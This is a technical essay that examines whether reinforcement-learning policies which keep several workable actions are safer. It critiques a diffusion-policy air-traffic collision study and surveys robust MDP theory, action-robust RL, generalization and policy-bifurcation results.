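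Mutual information can be high even when some behaviours fail, because a classifier can distinguish a successful route from a crash. It can also distinguish two slightly different paths on the same side. The measure describes which behaviours a code can call up, not how often the policy would choose them unaided. Being able to call up an alternative is probably more useful for a controller that must change course on demand.

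If engineers already know the possible modes, they can count them. Zhang and colleagues classify each run by the mode that it attempts and calculate the total variation distance from an even split:

$$D_{TV}=\frac12\sum_{m=1}^{K}\left|\hat p(m)-\frac1K\right|$$

Here $\hat p(m)$ is the observed share of runs in mode $m$, and $K$ is the number of modes. For two modes, this quantity compares with the effective number of modes as follows.

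| Split of runs | Distance from an even split | Effective number of modes |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0% | 2.00 |
| 65:35 | 15% | 1.91 |
| 97.6:2.4 | 47.6% | 1.12 |
| 100:0 | 50% | 1.00 |

All the runs have to start from the same state, because varied starting points can make a policy with one action per state look diverse. They also have to come from the same trained policy. Pooling runs from five policies that always push clockwise and five that always push counterclockwise would give a 50:50 split, even though no single policy uses both directions. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by finding the dominant direction for each seed before averaging.

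A policy may still have a mode that never appears in a sample of runs. If it never pushes clockwise in 50 independent runs, its probability of doing so could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level. With only 15 such runs, the upper limit is 18%.

Attempts also need to be checked for success, because counting them alone can credit a policy with an alternative that fails most of the time. In Rotate QR Code, the matched policy used its recovered fourth mode in 11.1% of runs, but only 40% of those attempts succeeded.

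## The air-traffic study that claims alternatives prevent collisions

Keeping several ways to succeed doesn't necessarily make a policy safer, but Li and colleagues claim that it does in air traffic. They trained a diffusion policy called Diffusion-AC to steer one aircraft through dense traffic, and it had far fewer near-collisions than PPO. They argue that Diffusion-AC can switch to its second- or third-best manoeuvre if its main one fails, while PPO has no alternative. They conclude that this makes Diffusion-AC more robust to "environmental perturbations and execution deviations".

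The fall in near-collisions is large and probably real. But Li and colleagues never blocked a chosen manoeuvre or disturbed its execution, and the two controllers differed in many ways besides the alternative actions they kept.

### The task

The simulated airspace is a square 400 km on each side, with three flight levels 300 m apart. Twelve straight routes cross it, and the traffic on them flies at a constant 800 km/h and never gives way. The controlled aircraft starts on the edge and must reach a random waypoint inside.

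At each step the aircraft can turn 5 degrees left or right, speed up or slow down by 50 knots, and climb or descend one level. It can also leave any of heading, speed and altitude unchanged, which makes 27 possible combinations. The policy observes the aircraft's own motion, the waypoint's position and the three nearest aircraft, regardless of how many others are present.

Two aircraft on the same level lose separation when they come within 10 km of each other. Li and colleagues count a distance under 200 m as a near mid-air collision, which ends the episode. An aircraft that has not reached its waypoint after 1,000 steps times out.

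Training lasted 10,000 episodes. Diffusion-AC started with 3 other aircraft and reached 36 over twelve stages, advancing to the next stage whenever at least 90 of the last 100 episodes had succeeded. The required separation also increased, from 4.5 to 10 km. Li and colleagues then tested each controller for 1,000 episodes at each of three densities, with 24, 36 and 48 other aircraft.

### How Diffusion-AC chooses

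Two value networks, called critics, estimate the value of all 27 actions, and the method uses the lower of the two estimates, $Q(s,a)$. It turns these values into target probabilities:

$$p^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{b}\exp\left(Q(s,b)/\tau\right)}$$

This is the formula for the optimum with an entropy bonus, with a temperature $\tau$ in place of the bonus's weight.

The logarithms of the target probabilities serve as 27 scores. During training, the software adds noise to these scores and the policy network learns to recover the original values. In operation, the network starts from 27 random numbers and removes noise in ten steps, which takes about 8 milliseconds. The software then discards any action that exceeds the aircraft's limits or breaks a fixed rule, and executes the most probable action that remains.

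Diffusion-AC therefore never samples from its final probabilities, and its choice in a given state can change only if different noise leads to different scores. At any point in training, each state has only one list of target scores, which a perfectly trained network would recover from any noise. The aircraft would then take the same action every time in a given state. The variety in its actions there must come from denoising errors, which can most easily change the choice when several actions have nearly equal scores.

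The published noise settings probably make those errors larger. With ten steps and a noise level rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, the noisiest list the network sees in training is

$$y_{10}\approx 0.95\,y_0+0.31\,\varepsilon$$

where $y_0$ is the clean list and $\varepsilon$ is standard random noise. The training input always contains most of the answer, so the network can do well partly by copying it. In operation the starting list is pure noise and contains none of the answer. If the software follows these settings, the starting noise may influence the choice of manoeuvre for reasons that have little to do with how good the manoeuvres are.

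### Fewer near-collisions, more timeouts

With 24 other aircraft, Diffusion-AC and PPO both succeeded every time. The next table gives the results with 48. Rainbow-DQN and Safe-DQN-X learn a value for each action and take the one with the highest value. Safe-DQN-X uses separate networks for safety and for reaching the goal. A fifth method, TD3, hardly learned the task and succeeded in 4.3% of episodes.

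| Controller | Success | Loss of separation | Near-collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-AC | 94.1% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| PPO | 93.3% | 10.7% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Safe-DQN-X | 91.2% | 7.2% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Rainbow-DQN | 90.3% | 11.3% | 5.4% | 4.3% |

The success, near-collision and timeout rates add up to 100%, so Diffusion-AC failed in 5.9% of episodes and PPO in 6.7%. That gap of eight failures in 1,000 episodes could easily be chance. But Diffusion-AC had 52 fewer near-collisions than PPO and 44 more timeouts, and both differences are far too large to be explained by chance in the test episodes.

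This exchange improves safety because a late aircraft is much better than a collision. But it fits poorly with Li and colleagues' explanation that policies with a single peak suffer from "decision deadlocks". A deadlocked aircraft should run out of time, yet timeouts were about 16 times as common with Diffusion-AC as with PPO.

More cautious flying could also produce fewer near-collisions and more timeouts, without any stored alternatives. Safe-DQN-X always takes its highest-valued action, yet it had fewer than half as many near-collisions as PPO and even more timeouts than Diffusion-AC. Diffusion-AC had 81% fewer near-collisions than PPO and about 59% fewer than Safe-DQN-X, which is the comparison the abstract reports.

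Training used at most 36 aircraft, and only the densest test, with 48, went beyond that. From 36 to 48 aircraft, the success rate fell by almost the same amount for both controllers, 2.8 percentage points for Diffusion-AC and 2.7 for PPO. Near-collisions rose from 0.3% to 1.2% for Diffusion-AC and from 3.9% to 6.4% for PPO, so Diffusion-AC remained much safer in absolute terms.

### What the reward encouraged

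Li and colleagues describe the reward in two ways. One version gives +1 for reaching the waypoint and subtracts 0.001 per step, 0.5 for a loss of separation and 1 for a near-collision. Under this version, a successful flight of 302 steps, Diffusion-AC's average in the densest setting, would earn about +0.7. The other version also subtracts the squared distance to the waypoint at every step. The reported goal rewards average about −96, so training almost certainly used the version with the distance penalty.

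That penalty is about 0.3 per step. A near-collision reduced the reward by about as much as three steps of ordinary flight, and it also ended the episode, which prevented further per-step penalties. This makes the near-collision rate a poor measure of how well each method had learned its training objective. PPO finished training with a slightly higher reward than Diffusion-AC. All five methods trained on the same reward, so its design does not directly favour Diffusion-AC.

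The safety part of the reward raises another doubt, because Diffusion-AC's average penalty was only 7% smaller than PPO's (1.98 against 2.14), even though it lost separation in about a quarter as many episodes. Only losses of separation and near-collisions incur this penalty. It works out to about 71 per affected episode for Diffusion-AC and 20 for PPO, which suggests that Diffusion-AC's incidents lasted much longer.

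The simulated distances and times are also hard to match to real flying. At the stated 30 seconds per step, 302 steps last two and a half hours, long enough for an aircraft at 800 km/h to cross the airspace five times. If the software checks distances only at the end of each step, an aircraft moving 6.7 km per step will usually pass through a 200 m danger zone undetected. The rates are still useful for ranking controllers within this simulator, but they are a poor guide to collision risk in real airspace.

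### Other differences between the controllers

PPO's action space differed from the 27 actions available to Diffusion-AC. PPO had continuous outputs for heading and speed and a separate discrete output for flight level, so it could not coordinate a turn with a climb when it was uncertain about both. Diffusion-AC scores whole combinations, so it can avoid unsafe pairs even if it always chooses the same safe one. Unlike PPO, it also learns from a store of up to a million past steps.

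PPO seems to have been trained with the same gradual increase in traffic, since Li and colleagues attribute the shape of both learning curves to this curriculum. They don't list the curriculum among the conditions shared by all methods, so it is less clear whether the other baselines had it too.

The researchers do not report how many training runs they used for the main comparison. In a separate test of Diffusion-AC's settings, they trained it five times with each value. With the default settings, its average success rate was 94.10% to 94.15% and its average near-collision rate was 1.20% to 1.22%. These figures nearly match the main table, so Diffusion-AC's result there is unlikely to come from one lucky run. They report no comparable check for PPO, although its results are known to vary between random seeds.

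The ablations, in which Li and colleagues removed one component at a time, avoid some of these problems. All of them used 48 aircraft.

| Version of Diffusion-AC | Success | Near-collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94.1% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Gaussian policy instead of diffusion | 89.2% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| One critic instead of two | 91.3% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| No gradual increase in traffic | 87.6% | 2.9% | 9.5% |
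| No guidance from the critics | 4.1% | 11.2% | 84.7% |

The Gaussian version provides the study's best evidence for Li and colleagues' explanation. It had more than five times as many near-collisions as the complete system and about as many timeouts, so in this comparison the complete system did not avoid near-collisions by timing out more often. Some aspect of the diffusion policy clearly helped.

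It is less clear which part of the diffusion policy prevents collisions. Replacing it with a Gaussian removed the alternatives, but also removed the joint choice among 27 combinations and the larger network that produced it. A plain network with 27 softmax scores, trained with the same critics and target probabilities but no denoising, would separate these effects. If it matched Diffusion-AC's 1.2%, diffusion would be unnecessary, and if it did so while putting nearly all its probability on one action, the alternatives would be unnecessary too.

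### First actions in three conflicts

Li and colleagues built three conflicts by hand to show that Diffusion-AC kept several manoeuvres. Each conflict began 60 to 90 seconds before a predicted loss of separation, and they placed other aircraft to rule out the simplest escape. They ran each policy many times from the same state and recorded only its first action. They then simulated the rest of the flight after each distinct first action and plotted the actions that led to success.

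In a head-on conflict, PPO mostly climbed and turned left. When another aircraft crossed its path, it mostly stayed level and turned right, and when overtaking a slower one, it descended and turned right. Diffusion-AC produced at least two clusters of successful first actions in each case. As well as manoeuvring like PPO, it often slowed down while keeping its altitude and heading.

This is good evidence that Diffusion-AC can choose different workable actions from the same state, and it avoids the mistake of pooling runs from different starting points. But it covers only three states. Both controllers also had similar success rates in these scenarios, so the extra options brought no visible benefit there.

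The first action also only begins a manoeuvre. Turning 30 degrees takes six steps, and Diffusion-AC draws new noise at every step, so it could start to turn and then switch to slowing down. The successful simulations show that it can usually complete a manoeuvre it has started, but not that it can change plans on demand.

Li and colleagues give the example of a policy that normally turns right but can go left or change level when weather or a restricted area blocks the right-hand side. The policy can respond this way only if the blockage appears in its observations, and the observations described in the study cover aircraft and the waypoint but not weather. If another aircraft blocks the right-hand side, the policy is in a different state, and even a policy with one action per state can have learned to turn left there.

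### What happened when the policy was more spread out

Li and colleagues varied the temperature and found more collisions when the policy spread its probability more widely. If alternatives prevent collisions, we might expect fewer. In this table, the timeout rates for the four numbered temperatures are what remains after subtracting successes and near-collisions from 100%. The last row is the version without guidance from the critics, which is equivalent to an infinite temperature.

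| Temperature | Success | Near-collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.92% | 0.88% | 8.20% |
| 1 | 94.10% | 1.20% | 4.70% |
| 5 | 94.28% | 1.57% | 4.15% |
| 10 | 92.39% | 2.42% | 5.19% |
| Infinite | 4.1% | 11.2% | 84.7% |

The sharpest policy had the fewest near-collisions but more timeouts than the policies at 1, 5 and 10. Moderate spread improved the overall success rate, so some variety may have helped the aircraft make progress.

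The way Diffusion-AC selects actions can explain the rise. Dividing the values by a higher temperature brings the scores closer together, so the same denoising error is more likely to change which action scores highest. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, an action whose value is 1 lower than the best, a gap as large as the penalty for a near-collision, would almost never win at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 10, it would beat the best action 24% of the time.

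The controller in these results switches between actions because of noise, and there were more near-collisions when it switched more. The results don't rule out a benefit from alternatives that a controller holds in reserve.

### Later air-traffic studies

In the closest later study, *Dynamic Weather Avoidance Based on Maximum Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) train an aircraft to fly around storms and reward it for following paths that vary in many independent directions. "Diffusion" here means spreading out through the possible states, not denoising. Their method avoided collisions more often than soft actor-critic, a standard form of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and they credit this reward with preventing policy collapse. They were trying to fix poor exploration, however, and variety can help training find one good route around a storm without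 leaving a second route in the finished policy.

Other studies made controllers more robust without trying to preserve alternatives. Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty*, gave drones inaccurate positions for the surrounding traffic. The learned policies could change both speed and heading but mostly changed only speed. They still lost separation consistently less often than a conventional geometric method, and training with position errors made little difference. A narrow range of actions was enough for this kind of disturbance, which never makes the favoured speed change unavailable.

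Training under the expected faults made a larger difference in *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution under uncertain perturbations* (Fremond, Xu and colleagues, 2026). They trained policies with position errors, lost communications and faulty sensors. The most resilient policy had a third as many critical safety violations as one trained in ideal conditions, but it was somewhat vulnerable when all the surrounding aircraft were uncooperative and changed their intentions.

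Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, come closest to a direct counterexample, because they used PPO with only three actions. Each delivery drone follows a fixed route and can speed up by 5 knots, slow down by 5 knots or hold its speed. During training, the software sometimes replaces the true traffic picture $S$ with a false one:

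$$\tilde S = S-\kappa\odot\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla V(S)\right)$$

It shifts every position, speed and heading by the largest plausible error $\kappa$, in whichever direction most lowers the estimated value $V$. A KL penalty then keeps the policy's action probabilities similar for the true and shifted observations. This teaches the drone to make the same decision despite the error, whereas Li and colleagues want a controller that can make a different one. The collision rate stayed near zero with up to 35% of observations corrupted, and the policy outperformed one trained without shifted observations.

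A pilot's late response is an example of an execution deviation. In *Collision avoidance in air traffic using recurrent reinforcement learning*, Zuocheng (2026) handles late responses with a version of soft actor-critic whose network has memory, and reports a considerable improvement from accounting for the delay. Memory helps because the right advice depends on whether the pilot has yet to carry out the last instruction.

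Frequent switching would also have drawbacks in real air traffic control. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, point out that a controller gives one instruction to turn 30 degrees rather than three to turn 10, because every instruction takes up radio time and the pilot's attention. They trained PPO to issue small turns in short bursts, and their software combines each burst into a single instruction. With five actions, the trained policy performed about as well as one with 37.

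Carvell and colleagues also criticise rewards that penalise only actual losses of separation, such as the one Li and colleagues use. In Carvell and colleagues' scenarios, aircraft must stay on paths that remain safe even if no further instruction arrives, so an aircraft does not need a second plan at the moment an instruction is lost or late.

### An experiment that would isolate the alternatives

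None of these studies repeats Li and colleagues' comparison or tests their explanation. To test it, an experimenter could start with a trained policy that gives substantial probability to several successful manoeuvres, then train a copy that always prefers the same manoeuvre but keeps no useful ranking of the others. This design removes every difference in network, reward and training data, and the two controllers fly identically in normal conditions if both execute their most probable action.

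The experimenter would then block the preferred manoeuvre at a critical moment. Diffusion-AC's software already discards forbidden actions before choosing, so this only requires changing the list of forbidden actions. The block has to cover the whole manoeuvre and last for several steps, because nine of the 27 actions include a left turn and banning one of them for one step would hardly matter. If stored alternatives prevent collisions, the original should do better than the copy, and the gap would measure how much the alternatives help.

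A third controller could respond to the same block by taking the action the critics rate next-best. If it performed as well as the original, the system would need a ranking of the alternatives but not a policy that gives them high probability.

Execution deviations need a separate test, in which the aircraft turns late or the wrong way and the policy receives only the aircraft's resulting position. Distinguishing a near-collision rate of 2% from one of 4% takes about 1,140 episodes per controller, only slightly more than Li and colleagues ran at each density. The experimenter would also have to repeat the comparison with several independently trained policies.

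## When spare actions help in principle

The claim that a collapsed policy is less safe rests on five premises, and some simple cases show when each of them holds:

1. In the states that matter, several actions would succeed.
2. Something then goes wrong that makes the preferred action fail.
3. At least one other action still works.
4. A controller that has kept the other actions picks a working one in time.
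5. A controller that has lost them does not.

The problem may be an *environment deviation*, where conditions in use differ from those in training, as when a route is blocked. It may also be an *execution deviation*, where the action carried out differs from the one chosen. In either case, a spare action prevents an accident only if all five premises hold in the same incident.

### Whether another action would still work

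A fallen tree on the right side of the road leaves the left side open, but ice weakens steering in both directions. Suppose going left and going right each fail in 10% of runs. If the causes are unrelated, both fail in 1% of runs, and a controller that always chose a side that worked when there was one would cut its failures from 10% to 1%. If every failure comes from ice, both sides fail together and the second option does not reduce failures.

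An alternative action can also become unavailable while the policy carries out its first choice. For example, a vehicle travelling straight at 20 metres per second that can accelerate sideways at 4 metres per second squared needs one second, or 20 metres of road, to shift the 2 metres required to clear an obstacle on either side. Suppose the policy steers left and detects that the left is blocked only after the vehicle has moved one metre across. The vehicle first has to cancel its sideways speed, so clearing the obstacle on the right takes another 42 metres. If the obstacle is now 30 metres away, only braking can help, even though both sides were available when the policy chose.

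### A visible change needs no spare action

A *Markov decision process* is a problem in which the current state and action determine the odds of what happens next. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, begins with the classical result that such a problem always has an optimal policy with one fixed action per state, as long as the policy observes the full state and the odds are known. This is because, as in a single decision, mixing actions earns only the average of their values, which cannot exceed the value of the best action.

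As in the air-traffic example, a policy with one action per state can still change its plan when the blockage is visible. With 100% probability, it can go right on an open road and left when a tree blocks the right. A policy that has collapsed in every state can therefore still avoid the tree, which contradicts the fifth premise.

A policy that has learned to steer right on open roads still has to learn what to do when a tree blocks the way. If every road in training was open, the network can only extrapolate to a blocked one, and it may keep steering right. A policy that splits 50:50 on open roads hasn't been trained on blocked roads either, so we can't infer from that split how it will act on them.

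### Two corridors

Spare actions become useful when the policy cannot observe what has changed. Suppose a robot has to pass through one of two corridors. One is blocked, and it is equally likely to be either. The robot cannot see the blockage from its starting point. If it enters the blocked corridor, it returns to the starting point unharmed and chooses again. It has no memory, so the starting point looks the same every time.

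A robot that always goes left gets through at once half the time, and the other half it tries the same blocked corridor forever. If it goes left with probability $p$, it needs $1/p$ tries on average when the left is open and $1/(1-p)$ when the right is open. The overall average is

$$\frac12\left(\frac1p+\frac1{1-p}\right)=\frac{1}{2p(1-p)}$$

| Policy | Through within 3 tries | Average number of tries |
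|---|---|---|
| Always left | 50% | no limit |
| 99:1 | 51.5% | 50.5 |
| 90:10 | 63.5% | 5.6 |
| 50:50 | 87.5% | 2 |
| Left first, then right (needs memory) | 100% | 1.5 |

Collapse does harm here. The 50:50 robot always gets through eventually, while the 99:1 robot can still take the other route but does so rarely that it needs 50 tries on average to get through. But the best policy in the table is deterministic and has memory, so it goes right once the left has failed.

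If entering the blocked corridor instead destroys the robot, the probability of success is $\frac12 p+\frac12(1-p)$, which is 50% whatever $p$ is, so the even split is no safer than always going left. If the left corridor is open 60% of the time, the even split is less safe, succeeding in 50% of runs compared with 60% for always going left.

Finally, if a window at the start lets the robot see which corridor is open, a deterministic policy that reacts to what it sees never fails.

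So the fourth premise depends on whether a failed attempt leaves time for another. The air-traffic conflicts that Li and colleagues constructed allowed at most two or three attempts, and their controller does not choose its action at random. If something it could not observe kept making that action fail without changing the state, the controller would repeat the action, like the robot that always goes left, except for any variation caused by denoising errors.

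### Planning for the worst case

The corridor calculation assumed that each blockage was equally likely. Engineers often don't know such odds and want a guarantee that holds whatever they are. A *robust* Markov decision process expresses this as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ R(\pi,P)$$

where $P$ is one possible set of odds for what follows each action, $\mathcal P$ is the set of all those that the engineer considers possible, and $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected return. It is as if an opponent read the policy and then chose the worst $P$ on the list.

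Randomising can help against this opponent even when a failed try is fatal. If the robot always goes left, the opponent blocks the left and the robot never gets through. If it splits 50:50, it gets through half the time whichever corridor the opponent blocks. Randomising therefore raises the worst-case success rate from 0% to 50%, although both policies average 50% when each corridor is equally likely to be blocked.

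This works only if the opponent must leave one corridor open. If it can block both, randomising doesn't help. The same distinction appears in the general theory. An uncertainty set is *(s,a)-rectangular* if the opponent can choose the odds of the outcomes for every action in every state independently. It is *s-rectangular* if the opponent chooses independently for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked, as when blocking the left means leaving the right open. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) recounts that randomising cannot improve the worst case in (s,a)-rectangular problems, and that Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) observed that it can in s-rectangular ones. Some s-rectangular problems still have a deterministic optimum if they meet further conditions.

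Wiesemann and colleagues use past observations to build a region that contains the true odds with a chosen level of confidence, then find the policy with the best worst case inside that region. With at least that confidence, the policy will do no worse in practice than its calculated worst case. The guarantee covers only deviations that keep the odds inside the region, so it doesn't apply to a kind of blockage that the region excludes.

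Grand-Clément proves a converse. If every choice of rewards and discount factor has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting point, then the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, or becomes so once we add all mixtures of its members. Random choice is therefore needed for some rewards and discount factors exactly when deviations are linked, but a particular task with linked deviations may not need it.

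An even split is not generally the best one either. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, two actions and a single unknown probability. The best policy chooses the first action with probability $\sqrt3-1$, about 73%, which guarantees a return of 0.85. An even split guarantees 0.67, and always choosing the same action guarantees nothing. For a convex s-rectangular uncertainty set, the best policy needs at most one more action in each state than that state has independent unknowns, so a state with one unknown needs at most two actions. An entropy bonus that spreads probability over all 27 manoeuvres in the air-traffic task would not approximate such a policy.

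Memory can help more than randomness here too. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with a reward of 0. The agent doesn't know which action leads to the good state, but it is always the same one. The table gives the guaranteed return for a discount factor of 0.9.

| Policy | Guaranteed return |
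|---|---|
| Same action every time | 0 |
| 50:50 every time | 2.37 |
| 50:50 once, then whatever the first result showed to be right | 4.29 |
| Knowing the answer from the start | 4.74 |

Memory stops helping if the opponent can also decide every outcome by a separate coin toss, because the first result then can't be used to predict the next. A 50:50 policy still guarantees 2.37 in that case, and no policy can guarantee more.

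All these gains from randomising require an opponent who knows the policy but not which action it will sample next. Rasouli and Saghafian show that a randomised policy cannot beat a deterministic one if nature sees the chosen action before responding. At the other extreme, a fallen tree doesn't respond to the policy at all. This model of an opponent fits better when someone is trying to obstruct the vehicle, or when a hundred vehicles with the same controller crowd into the same corridor.

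### When the machine does something else

Execution deviations need a different model, because the road is as expected but the action is executed wrongly. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) analyse two versions of this model in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, and the value of randomising differs between them.

One version represents abrupt interruptions, such as a sudden push. With probability $\alpha$, an opponent's action replaces the controller's action completely. Tessler and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy is then optimal. In a single decision, the expected value is

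$$(1-\alpha)\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(a)+\alpha\min_{b}Q(b)$$

and the opponent's term doesn't depend on what the controller chose. Hiding the choice gains nothing, so the controller should simply take the action with the highest value.

The threat of interruption should still change that choice, because it changes the values. Suppose a short route has five steps at which a single wrong action causes a crash, and a longer route has ten steps at which only two wrong actions in a row cause one. If 5% of actions go wrong, the vehicle survives the short route 77% of the time and the longer one 98% of the time. A policy trained for interruptions should choose the longer route every time, which makes it safer because the route leaves room for error, even though the policy keeps no second action in reserve.

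The other version represents a constant disturbing force, which pushes every action off target:

$$a_{\text{done}}=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,b$$

Here $a$ is the controller's action and $b$ the opponent's. Tessler and colleagues prove that some problems of this kind have no deterministic optimum. A steering example shows why. Let −1 be full left and +1 full right, and suppose the vehicle hits the obstacle if the steering it carries out is between −0.7 and +0.7. The opponent is a crosswind with $\alpha=0.2$.

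If the policy always steers full right, a full-strength wind towards the left turns +1 into 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the vehicle crashes. Full left fails in the opposite wind, and every gentler angle fails too. If the policy instead picks full left or full right at random, no single wind can make both fail, because each turn fails only when the wind blows against it at more than half strength. At least half the runs therefore succeed in any wind.

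This is the clearest case for keeping two distant actions when execution is unreliable. A Gaussian imitating this policy would sometimes steer into the obstacle. But the policy guarantees only a 50% chance of clearing the obstacle, while a vehicle that measures the wind before steering can turn in the same direction as the wind and clear it every time.

### Unfamiliar places hide information

The result for fully observed problems can fail to hold even when a controller sees everything relevant. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) explains why. A camera image may contain enough information to tell which way is open, but a policy trained on a limited set of images may misread a new one. The effect on the policy is then much the same as if that information were hidden.

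They make this precise by treating the unknown world as part of the state. After training, many different environments are still consistent with what the agent has experienced. They treat each test episode as taking place in one of these environments, drawn at random and fixed until the episode ends, without the agent knowing which. If the probabilities assigned to the environments are right, a policy's average return in this imaginary problem equals its expected return in the real test. Because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, the best policy generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may have to randomize its actions.

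To demonstrate the effect, Ghosh and colleagues turned the classification of clothing photographs into a game. The agent sees one image and guesses its label. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and tries again, and a correct guess ends the episode. DQN, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, learned the training images. When it mislabeled a new image, it repeated the same wrong label at every step. They compared it with a version that guesses at random after an initial mistake and another that works down its list of labels from the most likely. All three performed equally well on the training images, but DQN did worst on new ones.

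This is the two-corridor problem with more corridors, and it gives a formula for the best random policy. If label $y$ is correct with probability $p_y$ and a policy without memory guesses it with probability $\pi_y$, the average number of guesses is $\sum_y p_y/\pi_y$. The minimum is at

$$\pi_y\propto\sqrt{p_y}$$

When one of two options is correct, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, a policy that guesses at random with fixed probabilities until it is right does best with a 75:25 split, which takes 1.6 guesses on average. Matching the 90:10 probabilities takes 2, the same as an even split. Trying the more likely option first and then the other takes 1.1.

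The right amount of spread therefore depends on how unsure the agent is about this particular image. The policy should be nearly deterministic in familiar situations and more spread out in unfamiliar ones. An entropy bonus does not produce this pattern, because it depends only on the policy's probabilities and not on how familiar the situation is. Ghosh and colleagues prove that policies trained with such general-purpose randomness can do arbitrarily worse than the best possible policy in new environments. In certain goal-reaching tasks, however, adding entropy is equivalent to planning for a particular kind of uncertainty about the goal, and maximum-entropy training has a proven robustness bound for limited changes.

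Training can also remove the safer option because it looks slightly worse. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map, which it learns to do perfectly in the training zoos, so it learns to use the map. In a new zoo, the robot may misread the map, and then looking through the windows is better.

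This seems to strongly support the fifth premise, since the 5% difference in reward is enough to make PPO drop the option that the robot will need. But keeping both options at 50% is a poor remedy, because the robot needs to know when its map reading has become unreliable. If it reads new maps correctly 60% of the time and gets one attempt, it succeeds in 60% of runs by always using the map, 77.5% by splitting evenly between the two options, and 95% by always looking through the windows.

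Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, is meant to supply that knowledge. It trains four PPO policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns it, then rescales the results to add up to one. A penalty keeps each policy close to the combination. If three policies go left with 99% probability and one goes right with 99%, the combination is an even split, whereas a plain average would go right only about a quarter of the time. When all four strongly favor the same action, the combined policy almost always takes it.

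The LEEP experiments used four video games from the Procgen benchmark, which generates new levels automatically. After training on 200 levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of three games and about the same on the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was worse than that of the random policy it had started from, while LEEP avoided this decline. PPO had an entropy bonus throughout, so rewarding randomness in its actions did not solve the problem.

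The comparisons within LEEP give some support to keeping alternatives where the policies disagree. Averaging the policies' probabilities scored lower on new levels than using the highest probability. Four policies trained without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, so some of the benefit comes from having several policies. Ghosh and colleagues measured scores, not how often the agent recovered from a failed first choice. Bumping into a wall in a maze also does little harm, so these results apply best to tasks that allow another try.

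### Obstacles that force a jump

*Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) gives a different argument for richer policies, based on geometry. The problem it identifies is a controller whose action changes smoothly with the state. Neural networks normally behave this way, including the one that outputs the mean of a Gaussian policy.

In a simple example, vehicles start side by side in a line across the road, with an obstacle ahead. The leftmost vehicle goes round the left and the rightmost goes round the right. If the vehicle's motion and its controller are both smooth, neighbouring vehicles stay close together, so the line can stretch but cannot break. Its ends pass the obstacle on opposite sides, so some point on the line must hit the obstacle. The controller at that point averages a left turn and a right turn, so the vehicle drives straight on and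 crashes.

Zou and colleagues prove two theorems from this idea. One covers the case where the best plan sends some vehicles left and others right, so that their paths form a loop that cannot shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle. No smooth policy can carry out that plan. A smooth policy may still be safe, because it can send every vehicle round the same side, though some will take a longer route.

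The other theorem shows that a smooth policy cannot be safe at all, but only under stronger conditions. The starting positions must include a closed ring around the obstacle, every vehicle must be in the goal region by a fixed time, and any ring within that region must be able to shrink to a point. A smooth policy would have to move the whole ring into the goal region without breaking it or crossing the obstacle. This is impossible, just as a loop of rope cannot come off a pole without being lifted over the top.

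The abstract makes a stronger claim than this, that a safe policy must change abruptly whenever the free space has a hole in it. But one of the paper's illustrations shows a smooth policy that passes the obstacle safely on one side. Cars on a road approach an obstacle from one direction, so the theorem about suboptimal routes fits them better than the one about unavoidable crashes. A warehouse robot that may start anywhere around a pillar is closer to the case covered by the crash theorem.

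Zou and colleagues' algorithm, MUPO, outputs a mixture of Gaussians and uses the mean of the one with the largest weight as its action. As the vehicle's starting position moves across the centre line, the largest weight shifts from one Gaussian to another and the steering jumps from right to left. During training, the software limits how steeply each mean can change, so that the jump comes from the switch between Gaussians.

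They compared MUPO with two algorithms that learned smooth policies, soft actor-critic (SAC) and a variant called DSAC. In one simulated task, a vehicle had to drive around a stationary obstacle and return to its line. In the other, a second vehicle approached from the left, and the controlled vehicle had to speed up and pass ahead of it or slow down and let it pass first. MUPO and DSAC earned similar returns, and both seemed safe in the routine evaluations during training.

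The difference appeared in the stationary-obstacle task when the researchers started the vehicle on the centre line, 1 centimetre to its left and 1 centimetre to its right. MUPO switched sides abruptly and got past the obstacle. DSAC's steering changed gradually between left and right, so it violated the safety limit near the centre. In the other task, the smooth policies likewise blended speeding up with slowing down.

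Zou and colleagues describe the dangerous starting positions as a very small fraction of the total, visible only at a scale below a centimetre. If starting positions were spread evenly over 4 metres and the dangerous strip were 1 centimetre wide, one run in 400 would begin there, and 100 random runs would all miss it 78% of the time. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a smooth policy is safe, and a tester should search deliberately for places where the preferred action switches from one side to the other.

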